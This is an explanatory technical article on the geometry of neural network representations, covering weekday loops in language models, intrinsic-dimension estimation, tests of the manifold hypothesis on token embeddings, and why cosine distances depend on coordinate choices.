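# Regularisation and interpretability of learned manifolds: measuring geometric consistency in neural representations

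## What is a learned manifold, and what would make its geometry consistent?

A learned manifold is a smooth, low-dimensional surface on or near which a trained neural network places its representations of a family of inputs. A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced by a chosen layer is the network's representation, or embedding, of the input. A list of d numbers fixes a point in d-dimensional space, so many inputs give a cloud of points, with clusters, gaps and sometimes a line or a ring. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, use the shape of this cloud to infer what a network has learned. If the point for "Tuesday" lies between the points for "Monday" and "Wednesday", they might conclude that the network has learned the order of the week.

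How far the conclusion holds depends on the shape's geometric consistency, an umbrella term for several kinds of steadiness.

### From inputs to tables of distances

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives the standard definition of a layer's representation matrix X. Its n rows are the vectors the layer produces for n inputs, and each of its d columns holds the values of one coordinate, or neuron, across those inputs. With a language model, one also has to choose a position in the text, because the model computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word).

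The field mostly uses Euclidean or cosine distance to compare rows. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it depends on their direction but not their length. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, if three inputs have the two-coordinate representations a = (1, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (1, 1), the inner product of a and b is 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, contains the inner products of all pairs, and the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) contains the distances between them. Each kind of distance gives its own RDM.

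| Row | Gram matrix (columns a, b, c) | Euclidean dissimilarity matrix | Cosine dissimilarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0.29 |
| b | 3, 9, 3 | 2, 0, 2.24 | 0, 0, 0.29 |
| c | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2.24, 0 | 0.29, 0.29, 0 |

The nearest neighbour of a is c by Euclidean distance but b by cosine distance, which is zero between a and b even though they are different points. The Gram matrix determines both dissimilarity matrices. For example, the squared Euclidean distance between a and b is 1 + 9 − 2 × 3 = 4. The Gram matrix cannot be recovered from either dissimilarity matrix alone, because Euclidean distances do not depend on where the origin is and cosine distances do not depend on the vectors' lengths.

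### The week as a loop

*A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (Lee, 2023) describes a series of colour pictures of a person turning his head from left to right. Each picture consists of 3 × 728 × 1280 numbers, about 2.8 million, yet one number, the angle of the head, is enough to identify a picture in the series. The pictures therefore lie along a curve in a space of 2.8 million dimensions. A manifold generalises such a curve. It may bend through a large space, but any small enough patch of it looks like a piece of a line, a plane or a flat space of some fixed dimension. This intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold, which is 1 for the pictures.

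The days of the week are a standard example of a learned manifold in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the open-weight language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in calendar order around a circle. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the space around it has thousands of dimensions in a model of Mistral's size. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) drew such a loop for another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" through the model, averaged the vectors for each day, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. The shape of the curve between those averages comes from the fitting method, not from the model.

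Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. If the values and their representations correspond one to one and continuously, then (given a technical condition on the set of values) the two must have the same topology, meaning the same pattern of pieces, holes and branches. A stretch of years gives a curve, the wheel of hues gives a loop, and a concept with m separate values gives m separate points. The week is harder to classify, because it has seven values as a list of names but is continuous as a stretch of time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and that in practice they mean curved, low-dimensional structure that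 representations appear to lie on.

Curvature is the rate at which a curve changes direction as one moves along it or, for a surface, the rate at which the plane touching it tilts. A straight line has no curvature, and a circle has the same curvature everywhere. On a curved manifold, the straight-line distance between two points is shorter than the distance along the manifold, and the difference grows as the points get farther apart. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Tuesday are 0.87 apart in a straight line and 0.90 apart along the circle, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 and 2.69 apart. The distance along the circle triples, as the number of days does, but the straight-line distance grows by a factor of only 2.2.

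The Jacobian of a map from several numbers to several others is a table of slopes that shows how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For example, the map from an angle t to the point (3 cos t, sin t) traces a flattened loop. Its Jacobian is the column (−3 sin t, cos t), which is tangent to the loop. The column's length is 1 at t = 0 and 3 a quarter of a turn later, so the same small step in t moves the point about three times as far there as at t = 0.

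Some studies differentiate the map from an image to its representation, and others differentiate the map from a compressed code back to an image. Words cannot be varied by small amounts, so Gupta and colleagues perturb the vector at layer 2 of the model and measure the change at layer 28. They summarise the resulting Jacobian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

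### Separate questions under one word

A claim that a network's weekday loop is consistent may refer to smoothness, invariance or equivariance. Smoothness means that small changes in the input produce small, gradual changes in the representation, so the Jacobian is moderate in size and does not change abruptly. Invariance means that the representation stays the same under a change that should not matter, such as moving "Monday" from a sentence about trains to one about the weather. Equivariance is closely related, but the representation changes in a predictable way. For example, the loop is equivariant to replacing each day with the next if this replacement moves every point one place round the loop.

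A learned geometry is stable if the distances or neighbours among representations persist when someone retrains the network from a different random start, draws a fresh sample of inputs, or removes some of the coordinates. The geometry can also be consistent with something outside the network, either another model's geometry or a structure in the world, such as the calendar.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The simplest example is an encoder (a network that turns inputs into representations) that outputs the same vector for every input. Its Jacobian is zero everywhere, so it is as smooth as possible, and it is invariant to every change of input. The Euclidean distances between its outputs are all zero, and retraining it to output another constant or deleting half the coordinates leaves them unchanged. But the encoder is useless, because no one can tell from its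 output whether the input was Monday or Thursday.

This constant encoder can arise in practice. *VICReg* (2021) presents a method for training image networks without labels, in which two networks learn to give similar vectors for two views of the same image. It identifies the main challenge for such methods as preventing a collapse in which both networks produce "identical and constant output vectors". *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that this collapse is a best solution to its training objective. One term of the loss is the squared distance between the vectors for two altered copies of an image. Another is the error in predicting the vectors of hidden patches from visible ones. A constant encoder makes the first term zero, and a predictor that always outputs the same constant makes the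 second zero. Neither term can be negative, so no solution has a lower loss. The theorem does not cover losses that also push the vectors of different images apart, for which a constant encoder is no longer a best solution. However, the paper argues that pushing them apart does not guarantee against a gradual loss of dimensions.

A smooth encoder is not necessarily invariant. An encoder that copies a photograph's pixels to its output is perfectly smooth, but brightening the photograph slightly changes almost every coordinate of the output.

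The Gram matrix and both dissimilarity matrices also lose the coordinates of the vectors. Rotating the three vectors from the table by 90 degrees moves a to (0, 1), b to (0, 3) and c to (−1, 1), but leaves all three matrices unchanged. Deleting the second coordinate then gives different results for the two versions. In the original, a and c are both at 1 and b is at 3, while in the rotated version a and b are both at 0 and c is at −1. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) generalises this: for any rotation Q, (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ, so no comparison based on the full Gram matrix can distinguish X from XQ, even though subsets of their coordinates may give quite different distances.

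A learned manifold can have a consistent geometry that does not match the structure of what it represents. Suppose two networks both place the weekdays around a loop in alphabetical order. The loop could be smooth, reappear after retraining and match exactly between the networks, but it would not follow the order of the week, because Monday would sit next to Saturday. Klabunde and colleagues also point out that two models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations, so matching behaviour does not guarantee matching geometry.

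### Regularisation

Regularisation, in the textbook definition that Jeong and Han, in *Regularization*, quote in their lecture slides, is any change to a learning algorithm meant to reduce its error on new data rather than on the training data. The classical version, as Ghodsi, in *Deep Learning*, sets it out, adds a penalty to the training objective:

J̃(θ) = J(θ) + αΩ(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, J for the original objective, Ω for the penalty and α for how heavily the penalty counts. A common Ω is the sum of the squared weights, which contains no geometric term. Other penalties act on the geometry directly, such as the size of a Jacobian, the curvature of a surface, or a quantity that grows when representations crowd together. Giakoumoglou and colleagues use penalties of this last kind. Each is positive when the encoder collapses to a constant, so the constant encoder no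 longer reaches zero loss.

Lee uses autoencoders to show why the geometry of a learned manifold also matters for interpretability. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses each data point to a few numbers called its latent code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the point from that code. Lee calls the surface that the decoder traces out the "learned manifold". Training only for accurate reconstruction doesn't determine this surface, because infinitely many surfaces pass through the same finite set of points. Even if the surface is fixed, one can stretch the space of codes by any continuous, invertible map and undo the stretch in the decoder. This can change the distances between codes without changing the reconstructions or the loss. Lee compares this to maps of the earth, where the Mercator projection preserves angles but distorts areas, and the Gall-Peters projection preserves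 areas but distorts shapes.

A geometric penalty selects among solutions that fit the data equally well. The selected solution may be a good one, but a tidy latent space produced this way partly reflects the choices of whoever designed the penalty.

### What rests on the geometry

Many interpretability methods assume that distances or directions in a representation are meaningful. A probe, for example, is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a representation. A linear probe computes a score w · x + b, where x is the representation, w a direction and b a constant. In the three-vector example, the direction w = (0, 1) separates c, with a score of 1, from a and b, with scores of 0.

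Bends in a manifold can help a linear probe, so high curvature is not in itself a defect. Modell and colleagues show that a linear probe can recover a quantity z if a network lays it out along a simple arc, and can also recover polynomials of z if the curve winds through further dimensions, with coordinates proportional to z² and so on.

A monitor runs a probe while the model is in use and raises an alarm when the probe's score passes a threshold. A change to the representation can make the monitor less reliable even if it preserves every distance. Rotating the three vectors by 90 degrees as before, while keeping the old w, changes the scores to 1 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c. The probe no longer separates c from a, although both dissimilarity matrices are unchanged. Retraining can rotate a representation similarly, and a monitor that relies on a fixed direction then needs refitting. Retrieval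 relies on distances instead. A search system embeds a query and a set of documents, and returns the documents nearest to the query. With a as the query, the nearest vector is b by cosine distance and c by Euclidean distance.

Steering changes a model's internal activations during a run to change its output. The simplest way to move a sentence from Monday towards Thursday is to add a fraction of the difference between the two days' average vectors. On the evenly spaced circle of radius 1, adding half of that difference moves Monday's average to a point only 0.22 from the centre, far from all seven days. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that leaving the manifold in this way explains why steering with single directions is often brittle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a study of how language models represent their own predictions in numerical tasks, concludes that effective control has to respect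 the intrinsic geometry of the representations.

The alternative is to follow the curve. Gupta and colleagues replace the recorded vector h of a Monday sentence with h + σ(u) − m, where m is Monday's average and σ(u) is the point at position u on the fitted loop. As u moves from Monday to Thursday, σ(u) follows the loop, and at Thursday the added vector σ(u) − m is again the full difference between the two days' averages. This method assumes that the rest of the model responds meaningfully to points between the days. When they steered at an early layer, the output changed in steps, slowly near each weekday and abruptly in between.

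## Do representations lie on a manifold at all?

Researchers who steer a model along the weekday loop assume that a smooth surface runs through the gaps between the days. The vectors alone cannot prove or disprove this, because infinitely many smooth surfaces pass through any finite set of points if the surfaces can bend sharply enough. Researchers can, however, test whether the points fit a low-dimensional surface that bends only gently.

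### Estimating dimension from neighbours

If representations lie evenly over a d-dimensional manifold, the number within distance r of a given representation grows in proportion to r^d, just as area grows with r² and volume with r³. For example, if doubling r raises the count from 10 to 40, then 2^d = 4 and d = 2. A rise to 20 would give d = 1, and a rise to 80 would give d = 3. Plotted against r on logarithmic axes, the count follows a straight line with slope d.

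Counting needs a lot of data in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2²⁰, or about a million. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, call this a fundamental limitation, because the number of points must grow exponentially with the dimension. Their own estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Let μ = r₂/r₁, and let F(μ) be the share of points whose ratio is at most μ. If the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, then

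F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), and therefore d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

The derivation compares the ball that reaches out to the first neighbour with the shell between the first and second neighbours. At constant density, their volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The ratio of the shell's volume to the ball's is μ^d − 1, and its distribution does not depend on the density, so we can estimate d from the spread of μ across the points. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the special case at the median ratio, where F = 0.5 and d = log 2 / log μ. A median ratio of 1.41 gives 2 dimensions, and 1.035 gives 20.

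Facco and colleagues use all the ratios, not just the median. They plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimated dimension. With 2,500 points, they got 2.01 for a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled into a spiral) and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. A 20-dimensional cloud with many outlying points gave only 6.05, because a few very large ratios lowered the slope. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised this to 22.16 and hardly changed the other two estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that TwoNN was one of the best estimators among those that treat each small neighbourhood as flat.

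Noise and sparse sampling both distort the estimate. In another experiment, Facco and colleagues drew 50,000 points from a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the right answer, 2. Larger samples gave higher estimates because neighbours were so close that noise accounted for much of the distance between them. Very small samples gave estimates near 1, since any two points lie on a line. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on samples of many sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extended the method to ratios between the distances to farther neighbours. These estimators are more robust to noise and show how the dimension changes with scale.

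TwoNN fails on the evenly spaced weekday circle. Each day's two nearest neighbours are both at distance 0.87, so their ratio μ is 1, log μ is 0, and the formula divides by zero. The formula assumes randomly scattered points, but the seven weekday averages are regularly spaced.

### Reach and fibre bundles

These estimators return a dimension for almost any cloud of points, even if the points do not lie on a manifold. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) introduces a test that can reject the hypothesis that the points lie on a manifold, and applies it to the input embeddings of language models. These embeddings are a table with one fixed vector per token, so "Monday" starts with the same vector in every sentence.

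The test uses the reach to limit how sharply the surface may bend. The reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Sharp bends and sheets that pass close to each other both reduce the reach. Inside a ball much smaller than the reach, a manifold without edges looks nearly flat, so the log-log plot should be straight.

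A regular space can produce a bend in the plot. Consider a long strip 0.2 wide, with discs centred on its midline. A disc of radius 0.05 fits inside the strip, and doubling its radius multiplies the area by four, which gives a slope of 2 and matches the strip's two dimensions. A disc of radius 1 extends past both edges, and the part inside the strip has an area of about 0.40. Doubling the radius doubles that area to about 0.80, which gives a slope of 1, so the strip looks one-dimensional at this scale.

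A fibre bundle generalises the strip. Robinson and colleagues define it as a smooth map p from a space T onto a manifold S, the base, whose Jacobian has rank equal to the dimension of S at every point, so small moves in T can produce a move in any direction in S. The points that p sends to the same place form a fibre, and every fibre has the same shape up to smooth deformation. In the strip, p keeps only the position along the length, so the base is the long direction and each fibre is a short segment across it. One possible reading is that the base carries the signal and the fibres carry noise of the same dimension everywhere.

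Robinson and colleagues prove that in a fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, as long as the radius stays below the reach. Their counterexample is a strip that turns into a line at one end. A small ball around a point on the line contains only part of the line and gives a slope of 1, while a larger ball also includes part of the strip, so the slope rises.

### The test, and its results on four models

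The procedure for each token is as follows.

1. Measure its distance to every other token in the vocabulary.
2. Plot the number of tokens within radius r against r, with both axes logarithmic.
3. Estimate the slopes and look for changes, at smaller and at larger radii, up to an estimate of the reach.
4. Reject the manifold if any change in slope is significant at the 0.001 level.
5. If the change is an increase, also reject the fibre bundle for that range of radii.

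Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with three GPT-2 tokens. The curve for "#" has a steady slope of about 53, so a radius 10% larger takes in roughly 156 times as many tokens. The curve for "¢" bends at a radius of about 3.9 in a way that counts against a manifold but not against a fibre bundle. The curve for "$" bends at 3.8 and again at 4.0, and the bend at 4.0 also counts against a fibre bundle. These are only illustrations, because none of the bends reached the 0.001 level. The full results, from four open-weight models, were:

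| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Smallest p-value for the manifold test | Fibre-bundle rejections (smaller, larger radii) | Median dimension (smaller, larger radii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

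The rejections amount to between 1.0 and 1.4 tokens in every thousand, though Robinson and colleagues describe them as frequent. This is close to what chance would produce without correction for multiple testing, since tests at a level of 0.001 would reject about 50 of 50,257 perfectly regular tokens and about 32 of 32,016. Robinson and colleagues state that the p-values in their table account for multiple testing, so the counts depend heavily on that correction.

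The smallest p-values are stronger evidence than the counts. Even without any correction, if all of GPT-2's tokens were regular, the chance of finding a p-value as low as 3 × 10⁻⁸ among them would be at most 0.0015. For each of the other models, the corresponding figure is about 0.01 or less. A manifold must be regular everywhere, so one truly irregular token is enough to show that a vocabulary doesn't lie on one, and each vocabulary probably contains at least one such token. The evidence against fibre bundles is weaker outside GPT-2. Llemma's single rejection has a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and without a correction, about ten of its tokens would have p-values that low by chance.

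Robinson and colleagues also argue from the spread of the dimension estimates. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at smaller radii a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have estimates of 20 or less and another quarter have estimates of 531 or more. On their poster, the distribution has several peaks, one of which they label with numerals, months, days of the week and compass directions. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are far too few to measure hundreds of dimensions reliably by counting, so the large estimates should be read with caution. For Llemma, even the lower quartile at smaller radii is 4,096, the full number of coordinates in its vectors, so it is probably an upper limit on the estimate rather than a real measurement.

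Robinson and colleagues suggest that some tokens may be irregular because they have several meanings. The tokens that violate the fibre-bundle hypothesis include "affect" and "monitor", each of which can be a noun or a verb, and "aunder", which becomes "launder" and can then apply to clothes or to money. They add that these violations are more frequent at larger radii, as this explanation would predict, but their table has 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones. Comparing Llemma and Mistral also counts against the explanation, because the two models have identical vocabularies but their lists of irregular tokens share no word in the Latin alphabet. Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences to training, but chance rejections of the hypothesis would also produce them.

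### What a rejection means for the model's behaviour

A rejection has two possible causes, which the test does not distinguish. The token may sit at a singular point, such as a cusp or a crossing, where no smooth surface fits, or the surface may be smooth but have a smaller reach than the test assumed. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate accurately.

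A failure to reject at one point does not show that the whole shape is a fibre bundle. In the drawing of the strip that turns into a line, a point well inside the strip passes the test, even though the whole shape is not a fibre bundle.

The results also concern only the static table. The test did not examine vectors computed in the middle of sentences, such as the Llama-3.1-8B vectors from which Gupta and colleagues took their weekday loop. Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot reliably remove a singularity, because if the space of single tokens is not a manifold, then the spaces of (w − 1)-token and w-token sequences cannot both be manifolds. However, this argument is about sequences of static vectors, not the activations in later layers.

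A further theorem connects the table to the model's output. Suppose the token vectors have ℓ coordinates and lie inside some manifold of dimension d, the context window holds w tokens, and someone collects m output tokens. If m is greater than 2wd/ℓ but no greater than w, then a generic transformer (the type of network behind these language models) carries the space of input sequences into the output without changing its topology, so the singularities persist. Mistral's median dimension at smaller radii is 48, which gives 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 = 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. Pythia also meets the condition at smaller radii, but GPT-2 and Llemma do not. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens, more than its window of 1,024. With the lower dimensions estimated at larger radii, all four models meet the condition.

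From this, Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts have the same meaning and one contains an irregular token, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. On their poster, they say only that this may happen. They did not test the prediction, and they leave the effect of irregular tokens on the variability of responses for future experiments to measure. The theorem gives no estimate of how much a response would change. It also holds for generic transformers, so a trained model might be an exception.

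### Why pictures cannot settle the matter

Researchers often support claims about manifolds with pictures made by t-SNE or UMAP. Both algorithms place high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and try to keep close neighbours together. According to Robinson and colleagues, such methods find some smooth structure even when the data do not come from a manifold, instead of reporting an error. UMAP may fit a manifold with extremely high curvature, and the picture does not show this. UMAP's creators, quoted by Robinson and colleagues, concede that it may not be the best choice for someone mainly interested in global structure.

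A two-dimensional layout can show structure that is absent from the data. In a space of 99 dimensions, a hundred points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page at most three can be. Any layout of the hundred must therefore place some pairs closer together than others, and a reader may mistake the result for clusters or strands.

Pictures can also make a smooth shape look irregular. Robinson and colleagues plot the neighbourhood of the Mistral token "ember" using principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the points vary most, and point out an apparent cusp there. But the curve (t, t², t³) is smooth everywhere, and deleting its first coordinate leaves (t², t³), which has a cusp at t = 0. Reducing 4,096 coordinates to three could likewise have produced the apparent cusp at "ember", so the evidence for an irregularity comes from the test,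 not the picture.

### One manifold, or one curve per concept

The representations of one concept can trace a curve even when all representations together do not form a manifold. Suppose two concepts each trace a straight line and the lines cross at right angles. Each line is a manifold, but their union is not, because no patch around the crossing, however small, looks like a piece of a line or a plane.

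The test would detect this from a nearby point. For a point on one line at distance 1 from the crossing, a ball of radius 1 contains a length of 2, all from that line. A ball of radius 2 contains a length of 4 from that line and about 3.5 from the other. The slope rises from 1 to about 1.9, so with enough data the test would reject both a manifold and a fibre bundle, even though each concept has its own straight line. A word with two meanings could create such a crossing. For example, "March" might belong both to a curve of months and to a group of words for walking.

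The rejections in the four vocabularies therefore do not refute the weekday loop. A regular vocabulary would not show that the loop exists, since seven points on a gently curved 50-dimensional surface can be arranged in almost any way. Evidence for the loop has to come from the weekday representations themselves, including how the model responds to points between the days.

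## Which distances in a representation space mean anything?

Even if the seven weekday vectors lie on a smooth loop, we cannot conclude that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, because the distances depend partly on the coordinates in which the network stores the vectors. Two networks can compute exactly the same function but have different distances, angles and nearest neighbours at the same layer.

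### A stretch that the next layer undoes

Suppose the next layer takes a representation h and computes Wh, where W is a weight matrix. If we replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, the output doesn't change, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a choice of coordinates that has no observable effect.

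For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns (1, 1) into (1, 10), and the cosine falls to 0.10. If the next layer originally computed 2x + 3y, it can compensate by computing 2x + 0.3y, and its outputs for the two vectors are still 2 and 5. The stretch can also change nearest neighbours. Before it, (1, 1) is nearer to (1, 0), at a distance of 1, than to (3, 1), at a distance of 2. After it, the first distance is 10 and the second is still 2.

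Every invertible linear map preserves some properties. A midpoint remains a midpoint, a loop remains a loop with its points in the same order, and a retrained linear probe can separate the same inputs. Whether the weekdays form a loop in calendar order therefore does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but whether that loop is round does.

Cain tested how much the geometry can change by inserting such maps into two small trained networks. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two representations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared the lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the insertion. Their mean Jaccard overlap (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list) was 0.72. Cain interprets this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but the figure should be nearer 16%, because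 two lists of ten that share eight entries have a Jaccard overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and two that share nine have 9/11, or 0.82.

Cain also varied the strength of the map for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Strength here is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest. A ratio of 1 left all cosines unchanged. At a ratio of 20, about 37% of the inputs had a new nearest neighbour. Cain chose the maps by hand, so these results show what the network's function allows, not how far apart two ordinary training runs would end up.

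### Where the network's design limits the freedom

The argument needs a layer that acts linearly on h. Most layers also contain a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and few linear maps applied before a nonlinearity can be undone by another linear map after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones can. With ReLU, one can reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, so the tenfold stretch is still allowed, but rotations generally are not. For example, ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the two vectors by 45 degrees, ReLU gives (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). A matrix that sends (1.41, 0) back to (1, 0) sends (2.12, 0) to (1.5, 0), so no later weight matrix can restore both outputs.

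Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a five-layer image network that was about 87% accurate. They transformed one layer before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random maps of the permitted kind did.

Transformers add another restriction through the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Many of them apply RMSNorm, which rescales this vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves that one can rotate the vector before RMSNorm and undo the rotation afterwards without changing the result, because rotation preserves length. Stretching one coordinate cannot be undone this way. For example, rescaling to length 1 turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 3) into (0.8, 0.6). If we multiply the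 second coordinate by 10 before rescaling and divide it by 10 afterwards, the resulting vectors have the same directions as before, but their lengths are about 0.12 and 0.17 instead of 1. Because the error in length varies with the vector, a fixed weight matrix cannot correct it for all vectors.

An older alternative, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that moving this subtraction into the neighbouring weights gives the model the same rotational freedom as one with RMSNorm.

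*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the freedoms of the other components. The table combines its results with those of Godfrey and colleagues.

| Part of the network | Linear changes that nearby weights can undo | Can cosines change? |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors between two linear maps, such as the values inside an attention head | Any invertible map | Yes |
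| Neurons with ReLU | Reordering, and scaling each neuron by a positive number | Yes |
| Neurons with a sigmoid or GELU nonlinearity | Reordering | No |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | No |

So a cosine between two residual-stream vectors is more meaningful than a cosine between two value vectors in the same model. Separate training runs seem to differ partly by these permitted changes. Theus and colleagues used them to align the weights of pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models, and could then average the two models' weights with little or no loss of performance. Reordering neurons alone often left a loss barrier between the models.

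### Where the training loss limits it

Even if a network's design allows its representation to be stretched, the training loss may favour one scale over another. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this in a linear recommender system, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged.

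If X is the table of which users chose which items, the user vectors are the rows of XA, the item vectors are the rows of B, and the predictions are XABᵀ. Steck and colleagues compared two penalties:

λ‖ABᵀ‖² and λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first penalty depends only on the product ABᵀ, so every such rescaling is equally good. The second penalises the user and item vectors separately. If a user and an item each have the value 2 in some coordinate, they contribute 4 to the prediction and 2² + 2² = 8 to the penalty. The values 20 and 0.2 also contribute 4 to the prediction, but about 400 to the penalty. The second penalty therefore determines the vectors up to a rotation, which does not affect cosines.

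With the first penalty, the cosines can be meaningless. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so each item resembles only itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50 coordinates per vector, and found that the cosines between items differed greatly across three permitted rescalings. They cite earlier experiments in which the first penalty predicted held-out data better than the second, so good predictions don't show that the cosines can be trusted. The second penalty gives unique cosines, but they leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

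*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply, attributes the problem to the training objective rather than to the cosine. It proposes forcing every item vector to have length 1 during training, as do many contrastive methods, which train a network to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the cosine already ignores length and the arbitrary stretch has already changed the angles.

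Bouhsine states that only the trivial rescaling is possible under this constraint, but his proof has a gap. Take the item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. This works because the two items have identical squared coordinates. With many items in varied directions, no nontrivial rescaling can keep every length at 1, so the claim should hold in most practical cases.

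*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, with unlimited data, a broad family of training objectives for classifiers and language models determines the representation up to a linear transformation. Two perfectly trained models could still differ by a stretch, which can change the cosines at the last layer. Those cosines are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the model do not determine them uniquely.

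*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers. If the rest of the network changes local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, two optimal models agree at the earlier layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, because the square root rises from 0 at L = 0 to 0.14 at L = 0.01 and 0.46 at L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues also say that the condition on local distances is hard to test.

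Their measurements suggest that representations vary less between real training runs than the theory allows. For two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the best linear map from one representation space to the other left an average error of 13% of the space's diameter. The best rigid map (a rotation, reflection and shift, here with uniform rescaling) left 15%. Allowing arbitrary stretches therefore improved the match only slightly, and most of the mismatch remained under even the best linear map.

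### Choosing coordinates by convention

One could also put every representation into standard coordinates before measuring anything. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the cloud of vectors so that it has the same spread in every direction. With Σ the average of hhᵀ over the inputs, whitening replaces h with Σ^(−1/2)h, and the inner product of two vectors u and v becomes uᵀΣ⁻¹v. If someone first applies an invertible map D to all the vectors, Σ becomes DΣDᵀ, and the new inner product is

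(Du)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

The whitened cosines are therefore the same for every choice of D. But whitening gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the main direction. In Cain's digit network, the variance ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the weakest direction, and any noise in it, about 49 times more than the strongest.

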